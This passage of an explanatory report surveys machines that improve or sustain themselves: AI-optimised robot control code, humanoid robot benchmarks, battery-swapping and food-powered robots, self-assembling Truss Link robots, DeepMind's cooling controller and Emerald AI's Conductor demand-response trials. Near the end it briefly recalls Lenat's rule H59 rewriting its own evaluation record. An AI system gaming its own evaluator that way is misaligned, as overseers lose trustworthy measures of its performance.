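The Codex session raised the success rate by 8.5 percentage points but made each success almost 19 times as expensive. In Robocurve's follow-up, tools from Codex made the robot much cheaper to run. One likely reason for the difference is that Robocurve's arms started with finished tools, while Nvidia's figure includes the cost of everything the agent did during its session.

This suggests doing the heavy computation in advance. *ρ Robotics Harness Optimization* presents RHO, a system in which an AI improves a robot's control program before the robot starts work. The finished program runs without calling a language model for new code, whereas an earlier system made up to 66 such calls per trial. RHO's program succeeded in 490 of 700 trials, compared with 210 for a program that Codex wrote in a single attempt.

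On a second benchmark, which changes the objects, their positions or the wording of the instructions, RHO succeeded in 45% of 3,000 trials. Two dedicated models, OpenVLA and π0, failed under every type of change. Frozen code is fast and an engineer can inspect it, but the robot can't repair it during a task. Like Cully's robot, it has a good stock of prepared behaviour but no way to add to it.

### What a robot keeps from practice

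A model whose weights are frozen can keep what it learns from practice only in notes and code. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) introduced a benchmark based on this constraint. A model gets five practice runs at each of ten household and industrial tasks. It keeps only the notes and code it wrote, and is then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting.

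The robot is a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera on its head. Each model writes code to direct the robot, while a separate controller keeps it upright. GPT-6.2 Astra did best of the nine models, averaging 71.0 out of 100 and completing 61 of its 100 attempts. GPT-6 Astra scored 46.1.

All nine models could steer a robot through a warehouse without disturbing the packages, but they were much worse at picking things up. None got any laundry into the washing machine, and they placed only five dishes in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher. Whenever a model put a box on a shelf, the robot had pressed it between its palms without closing its fingers. In a separate test with a breakable dish, seven of the nine models broke it at least once, although their instructions described it as fragile.

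The new scenes make this a stricter check than the one MOSS had. But the score reflects both the model's general ability and the value of its notes, and separating the two would require comparing the same model with and without its notes.

Rapid progress on leaderboards isn't enough to show feedback. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that relative robot capabilities on its index rose more than ninefold in three months, compared with 2.4-fold in the previous year. Language models now hold the top two places. But Playground attributes the acceleration to the release of GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which were produced by the laboratories rather than by the robots.

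### Agents that improve the way a robot learns

Feedback is more likely if an agent can change how the robot acquires its skills. This is hard to do with robots because a failed grasp might be due to the camera, the fingers or the planned path, and TechTalks points out that a report of failure alone doesn't identify the cause. It adds that existing robot coding agents don't accumulate experience, so they may have to solve the same problem again.

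*RoboRSI*, whose name refers to recursive self-improvement, tries to fix both problems. One agent divides the task, a second writes a plan, a third carries it out and a fourth checks the record to find the cause of any failure. The system sends the failure back to the earliest step responsible. Once a procedure works reliably, the system turns it into reusable code, and the recorded movements can also train a dedicated model.

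A library of this kind can make later tasks easier, since a robot that can already open a drawer has less to learn about putting a cup in one. This is feedback between skills, but it is weaker evidence of feedback in the system that produces them, because the library can grow without any improvement in the four roles or the rules for storing skills.

Nvidia's ENPIRE has four modules, according to *AI coding agents taught robots how to install GPUs and cut zip-ties*. The first returns the robot's workspace to its starting state and checks whether an attempt succeeded, the second refines the robot's control policy, and the third tests policies on several real robots at once. In the fourth, which handles failures, a coding agent reads logs and research papers and can rewrite the training software, including the learning algorithm.

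The resetting matters because a person usually has to put the objects back after every attempt, which limits how many trials a robot can run in a night. Nvidia's researchers tried ENPIRE with Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code, and teams of these agents developed different learning algorithms on their own.

ENPIRE changes the robot's learning algorithm, which neither Bongard's nor Cully's robot could do. A better algorithm could help with every skill the robot learns afterwards. The agents that write the algorithms still run on models from outside companies, which don't improve when the robot does. A swap test could compare the original training software with the version earlier agents improved.

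## Robots that fetch their own energy and parts

A robot that resets its own workspace can practise all night if its power lasts that long. A mobile robot runs on a battery, which somebody has to recharge unless the robot can find a charger. Robots could already find chargers more than seventy years ago, before computers were small enough to fit inside a robot.

### From a lit hutch to a wall socket

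William Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist in Bristol, built two wheeled robots called Elmer and Elsie in 1948 and 1949 from war-surplus parts and old alarm clocks. People called them tortoises because of their shape and the way they moved. Each had a light sensor, a touch sensor, and separate motors for driving and steering. The light sensor turned with the front wheel, so it always faced the way the wheel was pointing. An amplifier strengthened its signal, and the tortoise responded in one of three ways:

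- If the signal was weak, the steering motor kept turning. The tortoise wandered in loops, which swept the sensor around the room.
- If the signal was moderate, the steering stopped and the tortoise drove towards the light.
- If the signal was strong, the steering started again and the tortoise turned away.

Walter put a bright lamp and a battery charger in a hutch. A tortoise with a full battery would drive towards the lamp from across the room, but turn away at the door because the light there was too bright. As the battery ran down, the tortoise's amplifier grew weaker, until even the light at the door produced only a moderate signal and the tortoise drove in. The charger then stopped the tortoise's motors until the battery was full. The lamp was then too bright again, and the tortoise left.

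Some invented numbers show the effect. Suppose that the signal is the brightness of the light multiplied by the strength of the amplifier, and that the tortoise approaches when the signal is between 1 and 10:

| Battery | Amplifier strength | Across the room (brightness 2) | At the door (brightness 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1.0 | 2.0, approaches | 12.0, turns away |
| Low | 0.6 | 1.2, approaches | 7.2, approaches |
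| Nearly empty | 0.4 | 0.8, wanders | 4.8, approaches |

The tortoise needed no battery gauge, because the battery acted directly on the amplifier. But as the last row shows, the tortoise risked being unable to head for the hutch if its battery ran too low while it was far away. Charging also left no lasting change, so the tortoise was no better at finding the hutch the next time.

In the 1960s, engineers at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory built a robot called the Beast that could recharge without a special charging station. It wandered the laboratory's white corridors looking for black wall sockets and plugged itself in when it found one. It had no computer, only dozens of transistors, and it used light sensors and sonar to find its way. In 2009, the PR2 robot from the California company Willow Garage opened office doors and plugged itself into ordinary sockets. Each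 of these robots needed less preparation of its surroundings than the one before, but they all had to stop work while they charged.

### Humanoids that change their own batteries

In July 2025, UBTECH, a robot maker in Shenzhen, announced a way to avoid most of the wait for charging. Its humanoid Walker S2 can replace an empty battery with a charged one in three minutes without switching off, according to EyeShenzhen's *Walker S2 swaps its own battery without powering down* (2025). The robot walks to a station, pulls out the old battery, puts it into a charger and inserts a fresh one. On its product page, UBTECH credits a two-battery design, which lets the robot switch between running on both batteries and on one.

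The share of time that a robot can work, its availability, is

availability = working time / (working time + time spent recharging).

Miller's *The Robot That Never Stops* (2025) gives the Walker S2 about two hours of walking per charge, and Xpert.Digital puts an ordinary charge at 90 minutes. Neither figure comes from an independent test, but they are good enough to show how much a swap can help:

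| After two hours of work | Availability | Working time per day |
|---|---|---|
| 90-minute charge | 57.1% | 13.7 hours |
| 3-minute swap | 97.6% | 23.4 hours |
| 3-minute swap and 10 minutes of walking to and from the station | 90.2% | 21.7 hours |
| 30-second swap | 99.6% | 23.9 hours |

A robot that swaps its batteries gets about 1.7 times as much working time as one that stops to charge them, because the spare set charges while the robot works. One spare set per robot is enough, since a set takes 90 minutes to charge and the robot needs a fresh one only every two hours.

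This gain can't grow much further, because availability can't exceed 100%. Cutting the swap from three minutes to 30 seconds adds only two percentage points. The robot's working speed matters more. UBTECH admits that the Walker S2 is only 30–50% as productive as a human worker, as Jacobs reports in *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans*. If that holds for every hour, 23.4 hours of robot work equals 7 to 12 hours of human work.

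There is better evidence that the robots work in factories than that they change their own batteries there. In November 2025 UBTECH announced mass production and deliveries, with orders above 800 million yuan. GeekWeek's *Jeden robot co 10 minut. Chiny uruchomiły fabrykę, która produkuje je masowo* reports that the thousandth Walker S2 left the factory that December, and that Walker robots move, sort and deliver components at the carmaker Dongfeng Liuzhou Motor. No public record, such as a log of swaps and failures over several months, shows regular battery swapping on a working production line. Jacobs attributes the ability to swap batteries to UBTECH's demonstration robots and describes most humanoids at work in China as pilot projects. People still have to change the Walker S2's hands when it moves to a different task.

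UBTECH unveiled a successor, the Walker S3, on 29 November 2026. TechNode's *UBTech unveils Walker S3 humanoid with eight-hour battery life* (2026) reports a longer operating time, and Faisal (2026), in *UBTech's Walker S3 Humanoid Works Eight-Hour Shifts and Swaps Batteries*, reports that a battery swap takes 30 seconds. A person could change a battery that quickly, so the swap time alone is not evidence that the robot changes its battery without help.

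### Robots that digest their fuel

A robot that works far from any power socket has to get its energy from its surroundings. Solar panels power rovers on Mars but don't work in a dark sewer, so researchers at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory tried using food instead. Their first attempt, built in 2000, was meant to catch slugs and turn them into methane for a fuel cell. Its arm could find and grab slugs, but the system could never have produced enough energy to run the robot, according to The Engineer's *The rise of the energy autonomous robot*.

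The group then switched to microbial fuel cells. In a chamber without oxygen, bacteria digest food and release electrons to an electrode. The electrons flow through the robot's circuits to a second electrode, which is open to the air. Hydrogen ions cross a membrane to the second electrode, where they combine with the electrons and oxygen to form water.

*Energetically autonomous robots* (Melhuish, Ieropoulos and colleagues, 2006) describes EcoBot-II, which carried eight microbial fuel cells filled with bacteria from sewage sludge. The researchers put one dead fly in each cell. The cells were far too weak to drive the motors directly, so they charged a bank of capacitors, which store electricity. When the capacitors were full, the robot moved a centimetre or two towards a lamp, measured the temperature and sent the reading by radio. Then it waited for the capacitors to recharge.

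The researchers burned dried flies to measure their energy, which came to 87.7 joules per fly. They also let the bacteria use up their existing food before each run, so that little of the energy would come from anything but the flies. In the endurance test with air-breathing cells, the balance was:

| | |
|---|---|
| Energy in eight flies | 701 joules |
| Energy delivered to the robot | 9.5 joules |
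| Efficiency | 1.35% |
| Running time | 264 hours |
| Average power | 10 millionths of a watt |
| Movements | 150 |
| Distance | about 2 metres |

A 10-watt lamp would use 9.5 joules in about a second. The totals imply one movement every hour and three quarters, but the paper's text gives an interval of about 14 minutes.

To feed itself, a robot has to get more energy from each meal than it spends on finding, catching and digesting it. EcoBot-II travelled about 2 metres on eight flies, or 25 centimetres per fly. Even if catching a fly took no energy, the robot would have to find one every 25 centimetres. Separate cells on a laboratory bench did much better, turning 15.9% of the flies' energy into electricity over 27 days. At that efficiency, the robot could travel about 3 metres per fly. A robot that had to hunt would still struggle in most places, but one that operated in sewage might not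 have to go far for food.

People did all of EcoBot-II's feeding, wetted its air electrodes with artificial seawater and topped up its cells with rainwater. Its successor, EcoBot-III, took over much of this work. It had 48 cells, an artificial stomach and a pump that pushed out undigested waste once a day. Ieropoulos, Greenman and colleagues (2010) report in *EcoBot-III* that the robot ran for seven days before a mechanical failure required human intervention.

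During that week, EcoBot-III moved along a steel track between supplies of wastewater and tap water in a heated enclosure. It used the energy from its food to gather more food and, according to The Engineer, did nothing else. This kept the robot running but left no energy for other work or for improving its body. Melhuish and colleagues point out that a bacterial colony can adapt to a new food over time, so a robot might still get better at digesting what it finds. That would be self-improvement by the living part of the machine, but the EcoBot-II trials did not measure it.

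Later work has focused on parts of the problem. For example, *Toward Energetically Autonomous Foraging Soft Robots* (Philamore, Ieropoulos and colleagues, 2016) describes the design of a soft mouth and an artificial stomach for aquatic robots.

### Robots that grow by adding parts

Food and electricity leave a robot's body as it was. Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Metabolism*, describe robots that add parts to their bodies. *Science Advances* published the work in 2025. One of the researchers is Hod Lipson, who also helped build the four-legged robot that worked out its own shape. They use the term robot metabolism for growth that meets two conditions:

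- The robot gets no physical help from other machines, except robots made of the same parts.
- The only supplies from outside are energy and more of those parts.

The robots' basic part is a motorised bar called a Truss Link. It weighs 280 grams and can extend from 28 to 43 centimetres. Each end holds a round magnet that can turn freely, so two bars can snap together at almost any angle. A bar lets go by contracting fully, which pulls the magnet back inside. A spring later pushes the magnet out again.

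A single bar can only crawl forwards and backwards. The researchers' main demonstration began with six separate bars at the top of a sloping course:

1. Three bars formed a triangle, and the other three joined at one point to make a star. Either shape can steer around an obstacle.
2. The triangle attached itself to the star. The result was a flat diamond with a tail.
3. The diamond crawled off a ledge, leaned against an obstacle and folded until its tail met its far tip. This turned it into a tetrahedron, a pyramid with six edges and four triangular faces. A tetrahedron moves by toppling over, so it can climb onto things that stop a flat robot.
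4. The tetrahedron picked up a seventh bar from the ground, swung it inside its body and used it as a walking stick.

Wyder and colleagues measured how far the different shapes moved with each step down a 10-degree slope. Converted to centimetres, their results are:

| Shape | Bars | Distance per step | Time per step | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single bar | 1 | 5.8 cm | 36 s | 9.7 cm per minute |
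| Triangle | 3 | 1.4 cm | 36 s | 2.3 cm per minute |
| Tetrahedron | 6 | 6.6 cm | 36 s | 10.9 cm per minute |
| Tetrahedron with stick | 7 | 4.8 cm | 16 s | 18.2 cm per minute |

The seventh bar made the tetrahedron 66.5% faster, which counts as self-improvement of the body. The robot covered less ground with each step but took more than twice as many steps in the same time.

The gain was not very reliable, though. With the stick, the standard deviation of the distance per step was about three quarters of the average, and the robot tended to veer off course. Adding parts doesn't always make a robot faster. The triangle could steer but moved at only a quarter of the speed of a single bar.

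### What people did for the growing robots

A person at a keyboard controlled the bars in all the physical experiments, sometimes by starting a pre-programmed sequence of movements. The robots didn't look for parts, check whether a new shape was better or decide to grow.

The researchers also designed the course around the changes they wanted. They found in simulation that a ledge and an obstacle would help the diamond fold, then built both. Over 37 attempts, they moved and tilted the obstacle and flattened the carpet while the operator learned the controls. The first tetrahedron formed on the sixth attempt after the last adjustment.

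The researchers simulated 2,000 runs of random movement, each lasting 20 minutes, to estimate how often the shapes would form without an operator. The diamond with a tail appeared in 44.3% of them, partly because the bars started close together. No run produced a tetrahedron. Wyder and colleagues argue that more runs would have produced one, and that Truss Links could therefore grow even if they moved at random. This may be true, but with no success in 2,000 runs, the chance of a tetrahedron forming in any one run is probably below about 0.15%. A control program that could recognise useful shapes would help far more than extra time. A robot with a good self-model might predict what a new bar would do before picking it up.

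The bars can also replace one another. When its battery runs low, a bar contracts and drops off. In one test, a tetrahedron latched onto a fresh bar, dropped the dead one, and kept walking. This repaired the robot but did not improve it, since it ended up with the same body as before.

The best evidence of feedback is another test, in which a finished robot helped make the next one. The helper, a tetrahedron with a stick, stood on a platform above a triangle and a star that had joined at one corner. It reached down through a slot, lifted that corner and held it while the loose bars connected. About ten minutes after the start, a new tetrahedron crawled away. The researchers needed 61 trials to find a good arrangement, but after the last change they made three tetrahedra in ten attempts.

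The researchers conclude that help from a robot makes a tetrahedron much easier to form. The help removed the need for a risky fall from a ledge. But the two methods used different terrain, and one success in six attempts and three in ten are too close to show which method works better. To measure the effect of the help, the researchers would have to try both methods equally often, with the same operator and comparable preparation.

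Larger robots also face a physical limit. A robot's weight grows in proportion to its number of bars, but the strength of its magnetic joints grows more slowly. A helper's magnet can't even hold the full weight of another tetrahedron, so the helper has to rest its stick on the edge of the slot. With these magnets, each added bar is harder to use than the last, which lowers the feedback ratio.

### The supplies that neither kind of robot makes

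Recharging keeps a machine running, and added parts can improve it. Either benefit would compound only if the machine could use the extra working time or ability to get more of what it depends on.

Robots that grow need bars, which people make and which cost more than $200 each in materials. A tetrahedron that can help others needs seven. If every helper turned seven loose bars into another helper, and all of them kept doing the same, one robot would become 1,024 after ten rounds. Those robots would contain 7,168 bars, with materials costing over $1.4 million. The doubling would stop as soon as people stopped supplying bars. The bars also have no charging circuit, which Wyder and colleagues list as a possible addition, so the robots that can grow can't yet recharge themselves.

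Battery-swapping robots need chargers and new batteries. UBTECH rates each Walker S3 battery for 3,000 charges, according to Faisal. If each charge lasted eight hours, a battery would last for 2.7 years of continuous work, or 250 days if each charge lasted two hours, as on the Walker S2.

Dexter (2026), in *UBtech открыла огромный завод, на котором роботы будут производить роботов*, reports on a UBTECH plant where robots will build robots, at a rate of one every ten minutes and 10,000 a year. Even if robots did all the assembly, someone would still have to supply the motors, chips and battery cells. Making more copies of the same robot also doesn't improve its design.

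In Jacobs' article, Michael Tam, UBTECH's chief brand officer, describes a more promising loop in which robots at work collect data, engineers use the data to improve later robots, and the better robots are given more work. This could be real feedback, but UBTECH has not published how much of any improvement comes from the data. The Walker S3 also has six times the computing power of its predecessor, which alone might explain any better performance.

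Both kinds of robot also depend on electricity from outside. The EcoBots could make their own from food, but supplying one watt would take about 100,000 robots with EcoBot-II's average output.

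## Data centres that regulate their own cooling and power draw

Data centres also depend on electricity from outside, and in many places the grid can't supply as much as their owners want. An owner can leave more of a limited supply for the computers by using less of it for cooling. DeepMind and Google built an AI system to do this in 2016. An owner may also get a larger supply by agreeing to use less during the few hours when the grid runs short, and the start-up Emerald AI has been testing software for this since 2025.

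### DeepMind's cooling controller

Almost all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, which fans, pumps and other equipment have to carry away. The best settings for this equipment depend on one another, on the weather and on how hard the computers are working. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) presented a system that uses neural networks to find better settings. DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014, developed the system with Google.

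In the 2016 version, a model predicted how a change of settings would affect the site's energy efficiency. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that the change would keep the data centre within its operating limits. According to MIT Technology Review (2018), the system could only make recommendations, and the data centre's managers decided whether to follow them.

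Google tested the system at a working data centre with the recommendations switched on and then off. ACHR News (2016) reports that cooling consistently used 40% less energy when they were on.

In August 2018, Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, described the next version, which applied its settings directly at several Google data centres. Heat Pumping Technologies' *Google puts cooling under AI control* (2018) and ITWeb give the steps:

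1. Every five minutes, the system collects readings from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect future energy use.
3. The system picks the actions with the lowest predicted energy use among those that satisfy its safety constraints.
4. The data centre's local control system checks the chosen actions.

Google's operators supervised the system and could take over from it. According to MacSurfer's *Google just put an AI in charge*, the saving was 12% at first, rose to about 30% over nine months, and should grow further as the system gets more training data.

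A controller that learns from its own operating records and then saves more energy has improved itself, but its early gains may not have caused the later ones. The data centre would have produced new records under any controller, and the weather also changed over the nine months. Google would have had to run a frozen copy of the first controller under the same conditions to separate these effects.

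### What a cooling saving is worth

Engineers measure a data centre's efficiency by its power usage effectiveness, or PUE:

PUE = total power / power used by the computers.

For every 100 watts of computing, a data centre with a PUE of 1.2 uses 20 watts of overhead for cooling, electrical losses and everything else.

Google's 40% saving on cooling reduced the overhead by 15%, so cooling must have made up about 37.5% of the overhead (0.15 / 0.40). Some reports, including MacSurfer's, give 15% as the reduction in PUE itself. That can't be right for an efficient data centre, because a PUE of 1.15 would fall to 0.98, which would mean the computers were using more power than the whole site.

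Suppose that a data centre has a 100-megawatt grid connection and a PUE of 1.2, and that cooling makes up 37.5% of the overhead. The owner then cuts cooling energy by 40% and adds computers until the connection is full again:

| Megawatts | Before | After the saving | With more computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | 83.3 | 83.3 | 85.5 |
| Cooling | 6.3 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Other overhead | 10.4 | 10.4 | 10.7 |
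| Total | 100.0 | 97.5 | 100.0 |
| PUE | 1.20 | 1.17 | 1.17 |

The saving frees 2.5 megawatts, of which about 2.1 can power new computers and the rest covers their overhead. The site gets 2.6% more computing on the same connection. If it had started with a PUE of 1.1, the same 40% saving would have added only 1.4%. Even eliminating all the power used for cooling in the first example would add only 6.7%, so this kind of improvement soon reaches a limit.

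The extra computing could help to train better AI models. If each doubling of training makes AlphaEvolve 20% better, as assumed earlier, 2.6% more training would make it about 0.7% better. But a better AlphaEvolve would not automatically improve the cooling controller, which is a separate system with its own networks and data. Someone would have to use the new model to redesign the controller, and the new controller could save only part of the remaining cooling energy.

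### Using less when the grid is short

In demand response, an electricity user lowers or shifts its consumption when the grid operator asks. This could help data centres connect sooner. Planners normally treat them as firm loads, which may draw their full power at any moment, including the hour of the year when the grid is under most strain. If the grid couldn't meet that demand, the data centres have to wait for new power lines or power stations. In Great Britain, the queue of customers waiting for a connection grew from 41 gigawatts in November 2024 to 125 gigawatts in June 2025, according to Emerald AI, EPRI, National Grid and Nebius' *Power-Flexible AI Factories* (2026). Data centres account for a significant share of the increase.

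If the local grid can spare 75 megawatts in its worst hour, it can connect either a data centre that always needs its full 75 megawatts or a 100-megawatt one that reliably cuts its use by 25% when asked. The flexible data centre gets a third more power for nearly the whole year.

A Duke University study estimated that this approach could make room for over 100 gigawatts of new data centres in the United States, Latitude Media reports. The estimate assumes cuts in power draw of about 25% for up to 200 hours a year. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) describes that as far less than 1% of the time, but 200 hours is 2.3% of a year. A 25% cut in each of those hours would reduce a year's electricity supply by only about 0.6%.

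This gain is much larger than the one from cooling, provided the owner can also buy a third more chips. Under the same assumption as before, a third more training would make AlphaEvolve about 8% better. The gain would come only once, though, and the next 100 megawatts would need more spare capacity in the worst hour, which better scheduling can't create.

The owner also takes on a risk. A British customer with a non-firm connection accepts that the grid operator may cut its supply by up to 100% when the network is under strain, typically without compensation. A data centre's owner would want to know that it could get through most of these periods by slowing down instead of shutting down.

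### How Conductor meets a target

Emerald AI's program, Conductor, decides which jobs to slow down. It works with four classes of job. A Flex 0 job, such as a chatbot answering its users, must not slow down at all. Over a period of three to six hours, Flex 1, 2 and 3 jobs may lose up to 10%, 25% and 50% of their average speed. A reduction then goes like this:

1. The utility sends a request. It gives the notice period, the power level to reach, how long to stay there, and how quickly power must fall and rise again.
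2. A simulator predicts how different responses would affect the cluster's power and the speed of each job.
3. Conductor picks a response that meets the target and keeps every job within its limit.
4. It then limits the power of some chips, pauses jobs, or gives a job fewer chips. A training job first saves its progress, so that it can continue from the same point.
5. Conductor measures the power and adjusts the limits if necessary.

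How deep a cut can be depends mainly on the mix of jobs. Colangelo and colleagues tested four mixes, each on 32 machines with eight graphics chips apiece. Their labels give a rough upper limit for a cut that lasts the whole period, if power falls in proportion to speed:

| Mix | Flex 0 machines | Flex 1 | Flex 2 | Flex 3 | Largest cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 20 | 36% |
| 2 | 14 | 0 | 4 | 14 | 25% |
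| 3 | 0 | 6 | 10 | 16 | 35% |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 20 | 38% |

In mix 2, for example, the 14 Flex 3 machines can give up the equivalent of seven machines and the four Flex 2 machines can give up the equivalent of one, for a total of 8 out of 32, or 25%. A data centre where 80% of the machines served chatbot users could give up only 10%, even if all its other jobs were Flex 3.

Paused chips still use some power, so pausing them saves less than the table assumes. Limiting a chip's power works better than the table assumes, at least at first, because a small reduction below its normal 400 watts hardly slows it. Further reductions slow it much more.

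Conductor can also divide the delay among jobs in different ways. To cut mix 1's power draw by 25%, it has to save the equivalent of eight machines. Under the strategy Colangelo and colleagues call "greedy", it slows two of the Flex 3 jobs by the full 50% and a third by 17%, and leaves the other jobs alone. Under the strategy they call "fair", it spreads the cut in proportion to what each job tolerates, so all the Flex 3 jobs slow by about 35% and the Flex 2 job by 17%. They got a good balance from a fair policy that combined power limits with pausing.

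### The trial in Phoenix

Colangelo and colleagues tried Conductor in May 2025 on 256 graphics chips in an Oracle data centre in Phoenix, Arizona. On 1 and 3 May, when two local utilities expected their highest demand of the day, the cluster had 15 minutes to cut its power use to 25% below its average and had to keep it there for three hours. Afterwards it had to stay below its earlier average, so that catching up on delayed jobs would not cause a new peak.

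The cluster met these requirements both times. It also made the cuts required in a re-enactment of a 2020 emergency in California, first 15% and then another 10%. In all, the researchers ran 33 experiments with 212 jobs, and every job stayed within its limit.

"Within its limit" allows a lot of slowing, since a Flex 3 job can run at half speed and still count as a success. The researchers also chose the jobs and labels themselves, with advice from industry partners. No paying customer had to accept a slower job, and Colangelo and colleagues acknowledge that some won't want to. Data centres may have to offer them lower prices or more computing in return.

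The test was also easier than a real emergency because the team had already measured how each job responds to lower power, and because peak requests of this kind come with 24 hours' notice, according to Latitude Media. The team had no access to the building's cooling or backup power and measured only the graphics chips, which at 400 watts each would draw about 100 kilowatts. A quarter of that is 25 kilowatts, far too little for a utility to notice.

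Emerald AI had a strong interest in the result. Ten of the study's 15 authors worked there, and the others worked for the utility Salt River Project, the electricity industry research institute EPRI, and Nvidia, which makes the chips. *Nature Energy* published a version of the study in 2026.

### The trial in London

In December 2025, Emerald AI repeated the experiment under harder conditions at a new London data centre run by the cloud company Nebius. The cluster had 96 newer Nvidia chips and used about 130 kilowatts. EPRI and National Grid, which runs the high-voltage network in England and Wales, sent requests through a web portal over five days. Conductor received no advance notice of when requests would come or when jobs would start and finish.

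| Test | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Power-station failure | 30% cut without warning | Reached within 40 seconds |
| Larger surprise cut | 40% | Reached in about a minute |
| Long shortage | 10–40% for 2 to 10 hours | Held for the full time |
| Football match | Fall as household demand rises | Followed the curve |
| Cleaner electricity | New power level every 5 minutes | Followed the signal |

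The first test imitated a lightning strike in August 2019, after which Britain lost 1.38 gigawatts of generation within seconds and about 1.1 million customers lost power. The football test replayed the surge of nearly a gigawatt when viewers of England's Euro 2020 match against Germany switched on their kettles. A 40% cut by the London cluster saves 52 kilowatts, so it would take about 19,000 clusters of this size to cancel such a surge.

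The highest-priority jobs kept 98.8% of their normal speed during a ten-hour power reduction. In London the researchers also checked their figures against meters on the racks, which hold processors and networking equipment, so the measurements are better than those from Phoenix.

All the partners report that the cluster met more than 200 targets. National Grid's *UK-first trial of AI Grid Technology* calls these "grid events", but the joint white paper counts 22 events, each of which could include several power levels and rates of change. The number of events is a better guide to reliability, because targets within the same event are not independent tests. A system that failed one event in ten on average would still have about a 10% chance of passing all 22. A grid operator would need to see many more events before relying on data centres instead of building a new line.

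National Grid also estimates that data centres could give back more than 2 of the 6 gigawatts it expects them to need in Britain by 2030, assuming most of them could cut their use by about a third. The London cluster ran mainly training and fine-tuning jobs, which tolerate delay, so the trial is weak evidence for data centres that mostly answer users' questions. The investment arms of National Grid and Nvidia both own part of Emerald AI, so the partners also had a financial interest in the result.

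### Moving work to another city

A data centre can pass a user's question to another site, though it can't delay the answer by three hours. Williams, Colangelo and colleagues tested this for *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (2026), using two Oracle clusters, one in Ashburn, Virginia, and one in Chicago. Each had 80 graphics chips, and both ran the same language model.

During a winter peak in electricity demand in Virginia, the researchers limited the chips in Ashburn to 375 watts each for three hours. The software that distributes users' questions detected that Ashburn was responding more slowly and sent more questions to Chicago, where power use rose by 3.1 kilowatts. Users in Ashburn would have waited about 30 milliseconds longer for an answer to begin, a delay too short to notice.

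Williams and colleagues describe this as moving 10% of "live" traffic, although a benchmarking program generated the questions. The method works only if the second city has spare chips and its grid isn't short of power at the same time. It could then make at least some Flex 0 jobs flexible.

### From kilowatts to megawatts

None of these trials involved more than a small part of a data centre. Two projects in 2026 were meant to change that:

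| Site | Power | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | About 100 kW (chips only) | Trial completed in May 2025 |
| London | 130 kW | Trial completed in December 2025 |
| Ashburn and Chicago | 60 kW each | Trial completed |
| Santa Clara, California | Several megawatts | Pilot announced in April 2026 |
| Aurora, Virginia | 96 MW | Opening planned for 2026 |

Silicon Valley Power (2026), the city-owned utility in Santa Clara, announced a pilot at a commercial data centre where Nvidia runs its own AI work. Data centres use 60% of the utility's electricity. If a power line fails today, operators may have to disconnect a whole circuit with three or four data centres on it. Nico Procos, the utility's director, told The Silicon Valley Voice that this might cut off 200 megawatts when a cut of 50 would be enough. With Conductor, the operators could ask the data centres to reduce their use by only that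 amount. The utility is willing to offer more power to data centres that agree to such requests.

Aurora, an Nvidia site in Manassas, is about 740 times the size of the London cluster. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Aurora would open later in the year, once a series of pilots had succeeded. Nvidia's *Blowing Off Steam*, written after the London results came out, still gives 2026 as the opening date. No measured results from Santa Clara or Aurora appear to be public yet, so the evidence for Conductor comes from clusters of about 100 kilowatts.

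Success at that size doesn't guarantee success at 100 megawatts. In a large data centre, the operator has to coordinate power and cooling for thousands of chips, and a sudden change in either affects the other. The London partners expect the same method to work, with Conductor also accounting for heat and cooling.

In February 2026, CPower (2026) announced a test with the software company Bentaus and the server maker Supermicro in which a cluster cut its electricity use by up to 75%. CPower calls the test a success, but the announcement doesn't give the duration of the cut, which is useful only if the jobs can tolerate it for long enough.

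Google has gone furthest commercially. It announced in 2026 that it had over a gigawatt of demand-response capacity, according to TechRadar's *Google, Nvidia, and Emerald AI launch Alliance to advance data centers*. The review *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) lists Google's agreements with five American utilities, including the Tennessee Valley Authority and DTE Energy. The capacity figure is the amount of power Google could give up if asked, not a measured reduction.

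In June 2026, utilities and data centres still lacked common rules for such arrangements (Trabish, 2026, *Data centers are ready to negotiate flexibility for speed*). In September, Emerald AI, Google and Nvidia founded an alliance to promote flexible data centres (Parker, 2026, *Emerald AI, Google and NVIDIA Launch Alliance*). One of its first tasks is to agree on technical specifications and ways to measure performance.

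### Who decides

A data centre that lowers its own power use may sound like a machine that manages its own supply, but people and separate programs share the decisions:

| Decision | Who or what makes it |
|---|---|
| When to cut power, and by how much | The utility or grid operator |
| Which jobs may slow down, and how far | The data centre's operator and its customers |
| Which of those jobs to slow this time | Conductor |
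| What the AI models on the cluster do | They run at whatever speed they get |

In Santa Clara, Emerald AI has no direct connection to the utility's equipment. The utility's operators send a request, and Conductor responds inside the data centre without human approval, since a person could hardly choose among dozens of jobs in 40 seconds.

Conductor slowed the jobs that were training language models on the London cluster, and it could have slowed a weather forecast in much the same way. The models had no part in managing the cluster's power. Google's cooling controller was also separate from the programs running on the computers it cooled, and engineers had set the limits it operated within.

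Conductor does change one part of itself. In London it learned how different types of job respond to a power limit or a pause, and used this to predict how unfamiliar jobs would behave. Emerald AI and its partners report that its predictions improved, but do not say by how much. Each type of job it learns may make the next easier to predict, which would be a small feedback loop. But its learning method stays the same, and once it can predict the usual jobs well, better predictions will hardly change how much power it can save.

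The meter is a good evaluator because Conductor can't rewrite it the way Lenat's rule H59 rewrote its own record. But a 25% cut is measured against what the data centre was using before, so an owner paid for each cut could run extra jobs beforehand and then stop them. Utilities that want to pay for flexibility will need to estimate what the data centre would otherwise have used.

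## AI in the control of electricity grids

The organisation that asks a data centre to cut its power draw has to match electricity supply and demand across a region at every moment. Machines do much of this matching automatically, and most of them are far older than modern AI.

### How a grid stays in balance

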